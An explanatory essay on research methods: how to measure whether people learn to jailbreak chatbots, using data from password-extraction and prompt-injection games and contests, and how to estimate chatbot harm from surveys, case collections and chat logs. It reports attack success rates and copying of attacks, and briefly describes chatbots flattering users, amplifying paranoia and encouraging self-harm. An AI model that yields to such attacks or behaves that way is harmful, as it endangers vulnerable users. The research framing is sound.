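Suppose 100 people each make the same number of attempts in the first session of a study. Eighty succeed in 5% of their attempts and 20 succeed in 25%. Before the second session, 60 of the weaker group drop out, perhaps because they are tired of failing.

| | Session one | Session two |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 80 people, 5% | 20 people, 5% |
| Stronger group | 20 people, 25% | 20 people, 25% |
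| Everyone present | 9% | 15% |

The rate rises by two-thirds even though each person succeeds as often as before. The simplest check is to look only at the 40 people who attended both sessions. They succeeded 15% of the time in both, so the rise disappears.

*Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017), a study of an online game unrelated to chatbots, shows how researchers can separate learning from sampling bias. Performance improved quickly over the first few games, but this could have been because better players were more likely to keep playing. The researchers restricted the analysis to rule this out, got very similar results, and concluded that the players had learned.

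The check can fail if luck affects who comes back. Suppose 100 equally skilled people each make one attempt with a 50% chance of success. All 50 who succeed return for a second session, but only 25 of the 50 who fail do. Of the 75 who return, 67% succeeded in the first session and about 50% will succeed in the second, so they seem to have got worse. If people did learn between sessions, this effect could hide their improvement.

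In many jailbreaking games, players leave once they succeed because they have finished. Suppose half the players have a 40% chance of success on every attempt, the other half have a 5% chance, and everyone stops at their first success. On the first attempt, 22.5% succeed. By the fifth attempt, most of the better players have left, so only about 10% of those still playing succeed, even though each player's chance of success has stayed the same.

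### What the password games measured

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and each success takes them to another level. The security company Lakera has run it since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version that 15,448 people played in October and November 2024. The models are now out of date, and a made-up password is much less sensitive than the weapons information in Anthropic's bounty.

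In the version that worked like an ordinary chatbot, 89.3% of players passed the first level, 62.4% passed the second, 24.4% completed the three middle levels, and 0.7% beat the last level. Among players who had completed the middle levels, 2.9% beat the last one. This is four times the rate among all players, entirely because it excludes players who hadn't completed the middle levels.

This filtering can reverse a comparison. In another version, the chatbot only summarised text, which made the early levels harder, and just 6.3% of players completed the middle levels. Of those who did, also 6.3% beat the last level, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary chatbot. But as a share of all players, only 0.4% beat the summariser's last level, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary chatbot. The summariser's higher success rate on the last level may just reflect stricter filtering in the earlier levels.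 The numbers of winners are small, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

Pfister and colleagues also calculated how many attacks successful players needed. Against GPT-4 in the ordinary version, the average was 1.4 attacks on the first level, 4.7 on the second and 86.6 on the last. These figures can't show whether players were improving, because the defences also changed from level to level.

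The averages also leave out everyone who gave up. On the summariser's last level, successful players facing GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, needed only 2 attacks on average, compared with 46.6 on one of the middle levels. Yet 83% of sessions on that last level failed. Presumably only a very few players got through, and they did so quickly.

The randomised version could support a much better test of learning. It presented the three middle levels in random order, so researchers could take the players who completed all three and compare how many attacks a given level took when it came first, second or third. If it took fewer when it came third, practice would be a likely reason. Pfister and colleagues used the random order to compare defences instead, but they have released their data.

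### Time to success, and the people who never succeed

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), an account of a contest to attack an email assistant, reports how many submissions each team made before its first success. The averages were 89 against one kind of filter, 159 against another and 506 against a third. The standard deviations were much larger than the first two averages and nearly twice the third, so a few teams must have needed a very large number of submissions, and a typical team probably needed far fewer than the average.

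Teams needed the most submissions on the first of the contest's four levels, against all three filters. Against the weakest filter, they averaged 157 submissions on the first level and between 46 and 55 on each later level. Teams may have reused what they learned on the first level. But the first level may also have been harder, and teams that struggled there may never have succeeded on the others, which would exclude them from the later averages.

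Like the Gandalf averages, these figures cover only those who eventually succeeded. A survival curve, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, includes the others for as long as they kept trying. If *nₖ* people make a *k*th attempt without having succeeded before, and *dₖ* of them succeed on it, the estimated share still without a success after K attempts is

(1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ ÷ nₖ), with k = K in the last bracket

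Suppose ten teams attack a filter. Two succeed on their tenth attempt, and the other eight give up after their hundredth. The successful teams needed 10 attempts on average, which makes the filter look weak. But the formula shows that 80% of teams still have no success after 100 attempts. The formula assumes that teams that give up would have done as well as those that continue, which is doubtful if teams give up when they have run out of ideas.

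Measured time to success also depends on the starting point. In the HackerOne capture-the-flag event described earlier, Bozdemir and colleagues found a median of 13.6 hours from the start of the event to a player's first solution, but about 19 minutes from when the player first opened a puzzle. The longer figure mostly reflects when people found time to play. Both medians exclude the 287 people who registered and solved nothing.

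### Pooled rates over the course of a competition

In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, people could test prompts in a practice area before submitting them. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that 7.7% of 560,161 practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of 41,596 submissions. People would naturally submit prompts that had already worked, so this gap could appear even if nobody learned anything general about attacking chatbots. In the 2026 competition on instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages, participants could also see the model's reply before asking for a judgement. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

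Dziemian and colleagues also plotted successes against attempts for each model. The totals rose in roughly a straight line, so the success rate per attempt stayed about the same throughout the competition. Participants may not have improved, or they may have improved but moved on to harder tasks after succeeding at the easier ones, which would have cancelled out the gain.

For several models, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that participants may have found an effective strategy at that point and kept reusing it. The plots can't show how many participants did this, or whether the others were improving too. GPT-5.1, which was harder to attack than most of the other models, was also added halfway through, and this alone would have lowered the combined success rate.

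*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes an arcade game designed to collect better data. Each player creates an account, reports any earlier experience with language models and tries to jailbreak up to six chatbots. The researchers planned to track how strategies change as people become more familiar with these models. They suspected that the average user was already better at writing prompts than a year before. If so, each year's beginners would do better than the previous year's, and the success rate would rise even if no individual player improved.

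The figures from all these games and competitions are pooled or broken down by level. None of them shows how one person's chance of success changes over repeated attempts against an unchanged target, so they don't directly measure how fast people learn to jailbreak.

### Copying an attack that worked

Tensor Trust, a game released in 2023, gives unusually good evidence on how attacks spread. Players protect an imaginary bank account with written instructions to a language model, and try to trick the models guarding other people's accounts. The game shows players the full text of every attack on their own account and whether it worked. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 to find out what players did with this information.

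Active players both receive and make more attacks, so comparing people who received an attack with people who didn't would exaggerate copying. Chen and colleagues therefore compared different attacks for the same player at the same moment. For each attack a player received, they picked up to five others that had circulated among similar accounts during the previous day but never reached that player. They then checked which of these attacks the player used against someone else within a week.

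| Text | Share used by the player within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and it broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.72% |
| In circulation but never received | 0.03% |

Players copied the attacks that had beaten them, and 81% of the copying in the two weeks after they received an attack happened on the first day.

In this part of the analysis, 8.9% of attacks used an exact text that the attacker had received before first using it, and these attacks made up 23.2% of the successes. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. A player who switched from the second kind to the first could expect to quadruple their success rate without getting better at writing attacks. Leaving out the received texts would lower the overall success rate from 6.3% to 5.3%, though without them some players would presumably have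 found something else that worked.

When participants improve, it matters whether they learned from practice or by copying each other. If they share a chat channel, one good idea can raise everyone's success rate in the second session, while a separate group with the same amount of practice but nobody to copy might not improve at all. Copying also makes participants' results less independent, as repeated attacks by the same few people did in Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study.

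Most of the players who copied were already attacking often. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, a successful attack was 17.4 percentage points more likely to be copied than a failed one. Among those who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Few beginners learned how to start from being attacked. Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked someone else, only six made their first attack with a text they had received.

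The targets also changed. Most owners who came back within a week of a break-in had changed their defence by the end of that week. In the 218 cases where Chen and colleagues could observe similar attacks on the same account before and after the change, the success rate fell from 54% to 24%. Over the same periods, the success rate of attacks of the same kind on other players' accounts went from 30% to 28%. Someone who kept sending the same text would therefore have seen their success rate fall by more than half, with no change in their ability. Companies that fix their safeguards during a study affect its results in the same way.

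### Do longstanding users get better at ordinary tasks?

The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, compares newer users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February and had Claude judge whether each succeeded. Longstanding users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

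Longstanding users might have asked for easier things, so Anthropic compared users only within narrowly defined tasks, such as building financial models for particular companies. This reduced the gap to about 3 points. Also adjusting for the model, the user's country and the type of use brought it back up to about 4.

These adjustments account for differences between conversations, but not for every difference between people. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and that people who signed up a year ago and then gave up on Claude don't appear in the data. The newer group may also have been unusual, because a rise in sign-ups around February brought in more casual users.

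Departures alone could produce the whole gap if less successful users were much more likely to leave. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 60% of conversations and half in 80%, everyone has the same number of conversations, and nobody improves. The average is 70%. If 58% of the less successful half leave within six months and everyone else stays, the average among those remaining is 74%. That is a very lopsided pattern, but people do abandon apps that don't work for them. A mixture of early adopters, departures and real learning seems likely to fit the evidence better than any one of these alone.

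The measure of success could also favour experienced users. They more often go back and forth with Claude instead of handing over a task in one instruction, so each conversation may have more chances to succeed. Their prompts also tend to need more education to understand, which might influence Claude's judgement.

Following the same accounts from their first month to their seventh would control for differences between early adopters and later users, because it would compare each person with their earlier self. But the model would probably change during those months. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out during the week of Anthropic's sample. Researchers could account for this by also comparing people who joined at different times but are using the same model on the same day.

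Even if learning explained the whole gap, it would be learning about ordinary tasks. Someone who has learned to get better financial models out of Claude hasn't necessarily learned anything about getting past its safeguards.

### Harm and hours of use

In 2025, OpenAI and MIT published a four-week trial of chatbot use and a companion analysis of data from OpenAI's platform. According to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, heavy use in these studies was associated with more loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence, and a subset of the most isolated participants drove these results.

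The trial can show what its assigned conditions caused, but not what the hours of use caused, because participants chose how many hours to spend. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the reason may be that lonely people choose to use a chatbot more.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness. A trial has 200 isolated people, who score 3 on a loneliness scale, and 800 others, who score 2. Half of the isolated people become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the others. The 200 heavy users then include 100 isolated people, and so do the 800 light users. Heavy users average 2.5 on the scale and light users about 2.1, even though chatbot use did not affect anyone's loneliness.

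Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which makes frequent or long chatbot conversations more likely. They also argue that chatbots can deepen isolation. Both could be true, and either would produce much the same association between hours of use and loneliness.

Measuring loneliness at the start and studying the change since then removes some of the problem. It doesn't help when a participant's relationship ends in the second week and they become lonelier and start talking to the chatbot every night.

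To find out what the hours do, researchers have to influence them at random. They could ask half of the participants, chosen by lottery, to stay under a daily limit. As in the crossed design suggested for the NIST pilot, people who ignored their instructions would still count in their assigned group. If the limit affects loneliness only through time spent with the chatbot, and each extra hour has the same effect, then

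effect of one hour a day = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in daily hours

Suppose people with the limit average 20 minutes a day and score 2.10 on loneliness, while people without it average 50 minutes and score 2.16. The difference of 0.06 for half an hour implies an effect of 0.12 for a full hour. Estimating the effect from the hours heavy users chose for themselves would give a different answer, probably a larger one.

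The average could still hide most of the harm. If chatbots make 5% of people one point lonelier and leave everyone else unchanged, average loneliness rises by only 0.05 points. A trial whose participants mostly have friends and stable lives might find no effect. Since the most isolated participants seem to account for the OpenAI and MIT results, later trials need to recruit enough of them to study separately.

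Studies also need to keep their participants. Suppose a trial assigns 500 people to each of two chatbots. In the first group, 450 people finish and 45 of them report harm. In the second, 480 finish and 48 report harm. The rate among finishers is 10% in both groups. But if everyone who left the first group had come to harm, the rate among all 500 would be 19%, and if none of them had, it would be 9%. The second group's range is 9.6% to 13.6%. The first chatbot could therefore be as much as 9.4 points worse than the second or 4.6 points better. These extremes are unlikely, but a harmful chatbot might well drive away the people it upsets. It might also keep people who have become dependent on it, so dropout can bias the result either way.

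Long use can also change how the chatbot responds, because its replies depend on what has come before. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried user with some level of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of several characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulation is a reason to study long conversations, but it doesn't show how often they harm people. Dohnány and colleagues also warn that safety tests limited to short simulated conversations may miss problems that arise in real ones, some of which last for days.

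### A model that isolates learning

To measure learning at jailbreaking, a researcher can compare each person with themselves. Let *sᵢₖ* be 1 if person *i* succeeds on attempt *k* and 0 if not. A simple model is

sᵢₖ = aᵢ + b·k + error

Each person has their own intercept, *aᵢ*, which absorbs any lasting advantage such as talent or earlier practice. The slope, *b*, is the average change in the chance of success from one attempt to the next. To see how the model removes differences between people, average the equation over all of one person's attempts and subtract the result from the original:

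sᵢₖ − (i's average success) = b × (k − i's average attempt number) + error

The intercept has gone. Someone who makes only one attempt contributes nothing, because their attempt number equals its own average.

If the calculation uses sessions instead of attempts, it excludes the 60 people who left in the first example. The other 40 succeeded as often in session two as in session one, so *b* is zero. A model with one intercept for everyone would instead give an improvement of six percentage points per session.

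If people stop when they succeed, a model with separate intercepts can still show improvement where there was none. For someone who fails three times, then succeeds and leaves, the fitted slope is 0.3, or 30 percentage points per attempt, because their only success comes last. This is true even if their chance of success was the same every time. Everyone should therefore make a fixed number of attempts, say 30, and move to a new task after each attempt or at set points, whether or not they have succeeded. The tasks should come in random order so that later ones aren't systematically harder.

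The model and its safeguards must not change during the study. If everyone starts on the same day and the company updates a filter in the second week, attempt number and date rise together, and the regression can't separate their effects. Participants should also work without seeing one another's attacks. If that is impossible, the study should record what each person has seen, as Tensor Trust did, and separately analyse attempts that use borrowed text.

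Giving each participant a separate intercept in the model accounts for different starting levels, but not for different learning speeds. Suppose half the participants gain two percentage points per session and the other half gain nothing. If the second group gets discouraged and leaves, the later sessions show a gain of two points per session, although the average for all the original participants would have been one. A study should report how many people remained at each session and how those who left had been doing compared with those who stayed. Paying people mainly for finishing would also keep more of the slow learners.

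Researchers could also measure the effect of practice by randomly assigning half the participants to ten hours of it and the other half to none, then having everyone attack the same frozen chatbot on the same day. The difference between the groups would be the effect of practice, provided that similar numbers of people, of similar ability, showed up from each group.

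## How many users report harm: surveys, case reports and chat logs

A trial can show whether a chatbot harms the participants, but not how many ordinary users have already been harmed. To study harm among ordinary users, researchers survey the public, poll volunteers, collect accounts from people who say a chatbot harmed them, or search companies' chat logs. They can estimate the share of people who report harm from a survey of a representative sample, and the share of conversations that look harmful from a company's logs. Polls of volunteers give much less reliable rates. Collected accounts can show how harm develops, but not how common it is.

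### 47% of users, or 47% of teenagers?

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, criminologists who study cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 for a paper published in the *Journal of Adolescence* in May 2026. Florida Atlantic University's press release on the study, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, reports that 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot at least once or twice and that 47.1% had experienced at least one of 13 risks, such as manipulation or encouragement to self-harm.

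The release is inconsistent about which group the figure describes. Its opening summary and a quotation from Hinduja refer to nearly half of users, but a later paragraph refers to nearly half of "the teens surveyed", which would include those who had never used a chatbot. The news service HealthDay (2026) repeated the figure as a share of all teens surveyed, while *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026), an article for parents, gave it as a share of users.

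| If 47.1% refers to | Share of users affected | Share of all teenagers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 47.1% | 28.4% |
| All teenagers surveyed | 78.2% | 47.1% |

The 47.1% is much more likely to be a share of users, since Hinduja, the study's senior author, describes it that way. If it were a share of all teenagers, more than three-quarters of users would have reported a harmful experience, and the release would surely have led with that. So the study probably found that about 28% of American teenagers had had at least one of the 13 experiences. With about 2,090 users in the sample, chance error on the 47.1% is only about two percentage points either way, while choosing the wrong denominator changes the figure for all teenagers by 19 points.

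The 13 experiences vary widely in seriousness. Gallagher reports that 32.3% of users said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, 23.1% felt manipulated or pressured, and 13% to 15% had seen messages promoting self-harm or suicide. The 47.1% figure gives equal weight to a teenager who refused to tell a chatbot their address and one whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm.

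The share of users who report "at least one" experience also depends on how many experiences the survey lists, because each extra item can only raise it. If users ticked each of 13 items by mistake 2% of the time, independently, 23% of them would report at least one experience even if nobody had had any. In practice, careless answers tend to come from the same few people, which would make this percentage lower.

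Some teenagers also give joke answers to surveys. Boys and 13-year-olds reported many of the harms more often than other groups. So did heterosexual teenagers, which the researchers found counterintuitive because earlier work had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Joke answers might explain part of this pattern, but 13-year-olds may also really run into more trouble. A question with an absurd answer, like the earlier one about nuclear submarines, would help tell these explanations apart.

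A reader of Gallagher's article could easily mistake the survey for evidence about jailbreaking. The article first gives 18.7% as the share of users whom a chatbot had encouraged to do something unethical or illegal, which matches the press release. It later gives the same figure as the share of teenagers who use role-play prompts to get round safety filters.

### What "nationally representative" can mean

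The university calls its sample nationally representative, but its release gives no details of recruitment or weighting. Researchers use the phrase both for random samples of the population and for volunteers chosen or reweighted to match the population in age, sex and race. Volunteers can match on all three and still spend far more time online than other people their age.

Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) describes its method more fully. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,458 teenagers, each paired with a parent, from a standing national panel between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a simple random sample of that size. Pew's sample was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people. The difference presumably comes mostly from weighting.

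The two surveys found similar shares of teenagers who had ever used a chatbot, 64% in Pew's and 60.2% in the university's, but different shares who used one frequently. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a later paper that cites Pew's results, reports that 28% of teenagers used chatbots daily, while the university found that only 11.4% used them every day or nearly every day. The respondents may have had different products in mind. Gallagher treats the "conversational AI" in the university's survey as another name for AI companions, and a teenager who asks ChatGPT for homework help every afternoon might not think of that as using a companion. If many respondents read the question that way, the 47.1% would describe users of companion chatbots better than users of chatbots in general.

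### Depression among people who ask chatbots for support

A study published in *JAMA Network Open* on 30 November 2026 surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. The news site PhillyVoice (2026) reports that 34.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, 27% had done so in the past month and 3.6% did so daily. According to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026), past-month users were 2.2 times as likely as the rest to have clinically significant depression.

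The link may exist only because depressed people are more likely to turn to a chatbot, just as lonely people may be more likely to use one heavily. These invented figures for 1,000 young adults assume that chatbots don't affect mood. Of the 300 who are depressed, 38% ask a chatbot for support, compared with 22% of the other 700.

| | Asked a chatbot for support | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 114 | 186 |
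| Not depressed | 154 | 546 |

Of the 1,000 people, 27% have asked a chatbot, the same share as in the real study. About 43% of those who have asked are depressed, compared with 25% of those who haven't. The odds of depression (the number of depressed people divided by the number who aren't) are 114 ÷ 154 for those who have asked, which is 2.2 times the odds of 186 ÷ 546 for those who haven't. Support-seeking alone can therefore produce an association as strong as the one in the study.

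The published 2.2 is probably an odds ratio too. HealthDay uses it both for how much more common depression is among chatbot users and for how much more common chatbot use is among depressed people. Only an odds ratio has the same value in both directions. If it is an odds ratio, "2.2 times as likely" exaggerates the difference. In the example, users are only about 1.7 times as likely as non-users to be depressed.

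Other results from the study also suggest that chatbot users were looking for help. They were 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have asked family. Depression is more plausibly a reason for seeking such advice than a result of it. The users weren't more likely to have seen a mental health professional, but cost and long waits could explain that.

Surveys of younger people also find an overlap between using chatbots for mental health support and seeking help elsewhere. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that Americans aged 12 to 21 who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice, with a wide 95% interval of 1.18 to 3.03. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000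 adolescents*, found that 92.1% of the English students who had used AI for support had also used some other form of help.

Chatbots may still make some depressed people worse by giving them bad advice or taking the place of a therapist. A survey that measures mood and chatbot use on the same day can't distinguish them from people who were already just as depressed when they started using one.

The share of people who ask chatbots for support also varies widely between samples, so any estimate of how many people are harmed, based on a harm rate among these users, depends on which share is used. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates ran from 3% to 70% of AI users. The next table combines some of the studies it lists with the surveys already described and one by the research institute RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young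 Adults Use AI Chatbots*, which reports on the same 12-to-21-year-olds.

| Sample | Share who had used AI for mental health support or advice |
|---|---|
| 24,132 students in England, past year | 2.7% |
| 428 US students, early 2024 | 5% |
| 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | nearly 20% |
| 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, past month | 27% |
| First-year applied psychology students | 40% |
| 499 US adults with a past or present mental health condition | 49% |

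Some of this spread must reflect real differences, because the studies cover different ages, countries and years. Recruitment probably explains much of the rest. Psychology students are unusually interested in mental health, and people with a diagnosis have more reason to look for support. The wording of questions also matters, since a teenager who once asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam might say yes to a question about "advice" and no to one about "support".

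### Did chatbots harm five million Britons?

*Research* (Advanced Television, August 2026) reported a claim by Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed over five million people in the UK. The article doesn't name a polling firm, give the sample size or question wording, or explain how Uswitch found respondents. Polls of this kind usually draw on opt-in panels.

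The main figure is that 23% of "AI users" said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. The article doesn't define AI users, but its other numbers suggest how Uswitch reached five million. It equates 18% of adults with nearly 10 million people, which implies an adult population of about 55 million. It also reports that 43% of adults had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal. Multiplying these gives

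55 million × 0.43 × 0.23 = 5.4 million

The headline therefore seems to cover only problems among people who had asked for personal advice. If the 23% applied to all AI users, and they made up 60% of adults, the total would be 7.6 million.

The total also depends on what people count as a real problem. Few people would say that someone was harmed by repeating a chatbot's mistake in casual conversation, even if it was embarrassing. Among the problems the article lists, 30% were embarrassment, 25% financial losses, 24% health scares and 21% damaged relationships. These add up to 100%, so each person may have chosen only one. In that case, about 1.6 million of the 5.4 million were embarrassed and 3.8 million had some other problem.

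Respondents had to decide for themselves whether the advice caused the problem. Some who lost money on an investment may blame a chatbot for recommending it, even if they would have bought it anyway, which makes the total too high. Others may have followed bad medical advice without realising it was bad, so the total leaves out any harm it caused them.

Sampling adds more uncertainty. If Uswitch polled 1,000 adults, about 430 would have asked a chatbot for personal advice, and 99 of those would have reported a problem. Each of the 99 would represent about 55,000 Britons. Chance error alone would put the estimate anywhere from 4.5 to 6.4 million. If the respondents used AI more than the public does, and only 30% of British adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, the estimate would fall to 3.8 million.

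Careless answers matter less here than they would for a rare harm. If 5% of the people with nothing to report had said yes, the true rate would be 19% instead of 23%, and the total would still be about 4.5 million. The claim might be roughly right, but readers can't check it from the article, and it isn't a sound estimate of how many people chatbots have harmed.

### What collections of cases can show

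Researchers also look for harmed people directly, by searching news and incident reports or asking for volunteers. *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper about chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, lists studies that sorted cases into types, collected first-person accounts or analysed conversations. These methods can find harm too rare to show up in a survey. If one user in 100,000 developed a serious delusion, a survey of 3,000 users would have a 3% chance of including at least one.

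*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed complete chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had caused them psychological harm. Some responded to an online survey that the researchers advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally.

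Chat logs can show details that a survey answer such as "I felt manipulated" leaves out, including the order of events, which people often misremember. A researcher can check whether a user mentioned a strange belief before the chatbot encouraged it, how the chatbot's replies changed over the following weeks, and whether it ever suggested talking to someone else.

The logs can't show what share of users become deluded, because every participant already believed a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers also left out logs with no evidence of delusions. That makes sense in a study of how delusions develop, but it guarantees that delusions appear in all 19 logs.

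The 19 people probably also include too many who recovered, or at least began to doubt their delusions, because volunteers had to recognise that something had gone wrong. Someone who still believes that a chatbot helped them discover a new law of physics wouldn't answer an advertisement about harm, and people who had died or were too ill couldn't volunteer.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) also depends on users recognizing their own problem. It draws on posts by teenagers who realized they relied too much on a chatbot and were willing to tell strangers about it. These posts can show what overreliance feels like and how people try to stop, but not how common it is, even among Reddit users, because people with nothing to complain about have little reason to post.

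News reports and incident databases miss different people. Editors prefer dramatic stories, and families who file lawsuits are easier to find than those who grieve in private. For an incident to be reported, someone must also know that a chatbot was involved. Jonathan Cantor, a co-author of the survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, said in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that many young people seem to use chatbots for mental health advice without their parents or clinicians knowing. If one of them came to harm, the adults most likely to report it might never learn about the chatbot.

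The number of cases in a collection is roughly

users × share harmed × chance that a harmed user enters the collection

Researchers rarely know what share of harmed people report their cases, and that share can change quickly. If a collection grows from 100 cases to 200 in the month after a television documentary, chatbots may have become more harmful, or more harmed people may have learned that they could report it.

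Statisticians can sometimes compare two lists of cases to estimate how many are missing from both. If one list has 50 people, another has 20, and 10 people appear on both, then the first list contains half of the second. If it also contains half of all cases, there must be about 100. The calculation only works if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. In the study of delusional spirals, some participants had also shared their logs with journalists and featured in prominent reporting, and the researchers interviewed many of the participants for a separate study. With so much overlap, the estimate would be far too low. A news story, a chat log study and an interview study may also all describe the same person.

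### Comparing cases with users who came to no harm

According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), documented cases of emotional harm have generally involved people turning to chatbots for romance, intimacy or mental health support. These uses may well be especially dangerous, but the documented cases alone don't show this, because many people who come to no harm use chatbots in the same way. In the *Journal of Adolescence* survey, 60.1% of teenage users wanted friendship, 49.2% wanted emotional or mental health support, and more than a third wanted romantic companionship.

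To measure how much extra risk a use carries, researchers need a comparison group of unharmed users. Suppose that 90% of cases involve companionship, which makes the odds 9 to 1. If half of unharmed users also want companionship, their odds are 1 to 1, so companionship is associated with nine times the risk. If 80% of them want it, their odds are 4 to 1, and the risk is 2.25 times as high. These figures are ratios of odds, which are very close to ratios of risks when the harm is rare. Medical researchers call this a case-control study. It can show which uses carry more risk even if no one knows how many users are harmed overall, provided that the cases are typical of harmed users.

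Chat logs need a comparison group as well. If most of the chatbot's replies in a deluded person's log flatter the user, the flattery may have contributed to the delusion, or the chatbot may flatter everyone that much. The best comparison would be logs from people who talked to the same model for just as long and came to no harm. *DelusionEval* notes that existing collections of everyday conversations don't capture the long exchanges and emotional dynamics that matter here.

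### What companies can see in their own records

A company can search its chat logs for signs of harm without waiting for users to report it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It used an automated, privacy-preserving process to look for "disempowerment", which includes cases where a chatbot may distort a user's picture of reality. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

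The paper also estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076%) with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This is an estimate of conversations that carry a serious risk, not of people who end up with false beliefs. The researchers separately counted cases where disempowerment seemed to have actually happened, which were less common.

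At that rate, the sample would have contained about 1,140 such conversations, so chance error is only about 6% either way. Mistakes by the detector matter much more. If *f* is the share of conversations it flags, *s* is the share of real cases it catches, and *q* is the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake, the true rate is

(f − q) ÷ (s − q)

If the detector catches 90% of real cases and never flags a harmless conversation, a flagged rate of 0.076% implies a true rate of 0.084%. If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 harmless conversations, the true rate is 0.051%, and about 40% of the flagged conversations are mistakes. A detector that was right about 99.9% of harmless conversations would flag 0.1% of conversations even if none were harmful, which is more than the 0.076% flagged here.

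The figure of 76,000 also depends on people using the other chatbot much as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations were on technical subjects such as software development, which carried very little risk. If all the risk came from the other 60%, the rate among those conversations was 0.127%. A chatbot where only 10% of conversations were technical would then have a rate of 0.114%, or 114,000 a day.

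Some kinds of harm don't show up in chat logs. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's advice may never mention it, and someone upset by a chatbot may stop using it. If a belief develops over fifty conversations, each conversation may look harmless on its own. The sample also covered only one week of consumer accounts.

### Conversations, messages and people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the figures significantly.

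The 0.07% of ChatGPT users and the 0.076% of Claude conversations look almost the same, but they have different units. If everyone has 20 conversations a week and the risky ones are spread evenly, about 1.5% of users have at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)²⁰ ≈ 0.015

If instead the risky conversations all come from people whose every conversation is risky, only 0.076% of users are affected. The same rate per conversation can therefore correspond to shares of affected users that differ by a factor of 20. Anthropic could find out which share is closer to the truth by counting accounts as well as conversations.

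Rates per message tend to be lower still, because people in crisis also write about other things. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. A company could report the rate per message to look good, or the rate per user to argue for more money for its safety team, and either figure would be accurate.

The time period matters in the same way. The total for a year would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The true total must lie between the two, and a single week's data can't narrow that range.

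Signs of crisis are also different from harm caused by a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high-school students had considered attempting suicide. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, and someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may get worse, get help or stay the same. OpenAI's figures show how many people its safeguards need to work for. To estimate how many people ChatGPT harmed, the company would also need to know what happened to these users afterwards and what would have happened without ChatGPT.

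The chatbot that harms more people may harm a smaller share of its users. If one chatbot harms 0.1% of its 800 million users and another harms 2% of its 10 million, the first harms 800,000 people and the second 200,000. A health service planning for new patients should worry more about the first, but a parent choosing between them should avoid the second, which is 20 times as likely to harm any one user.

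## Recruiting the people a harm concerns

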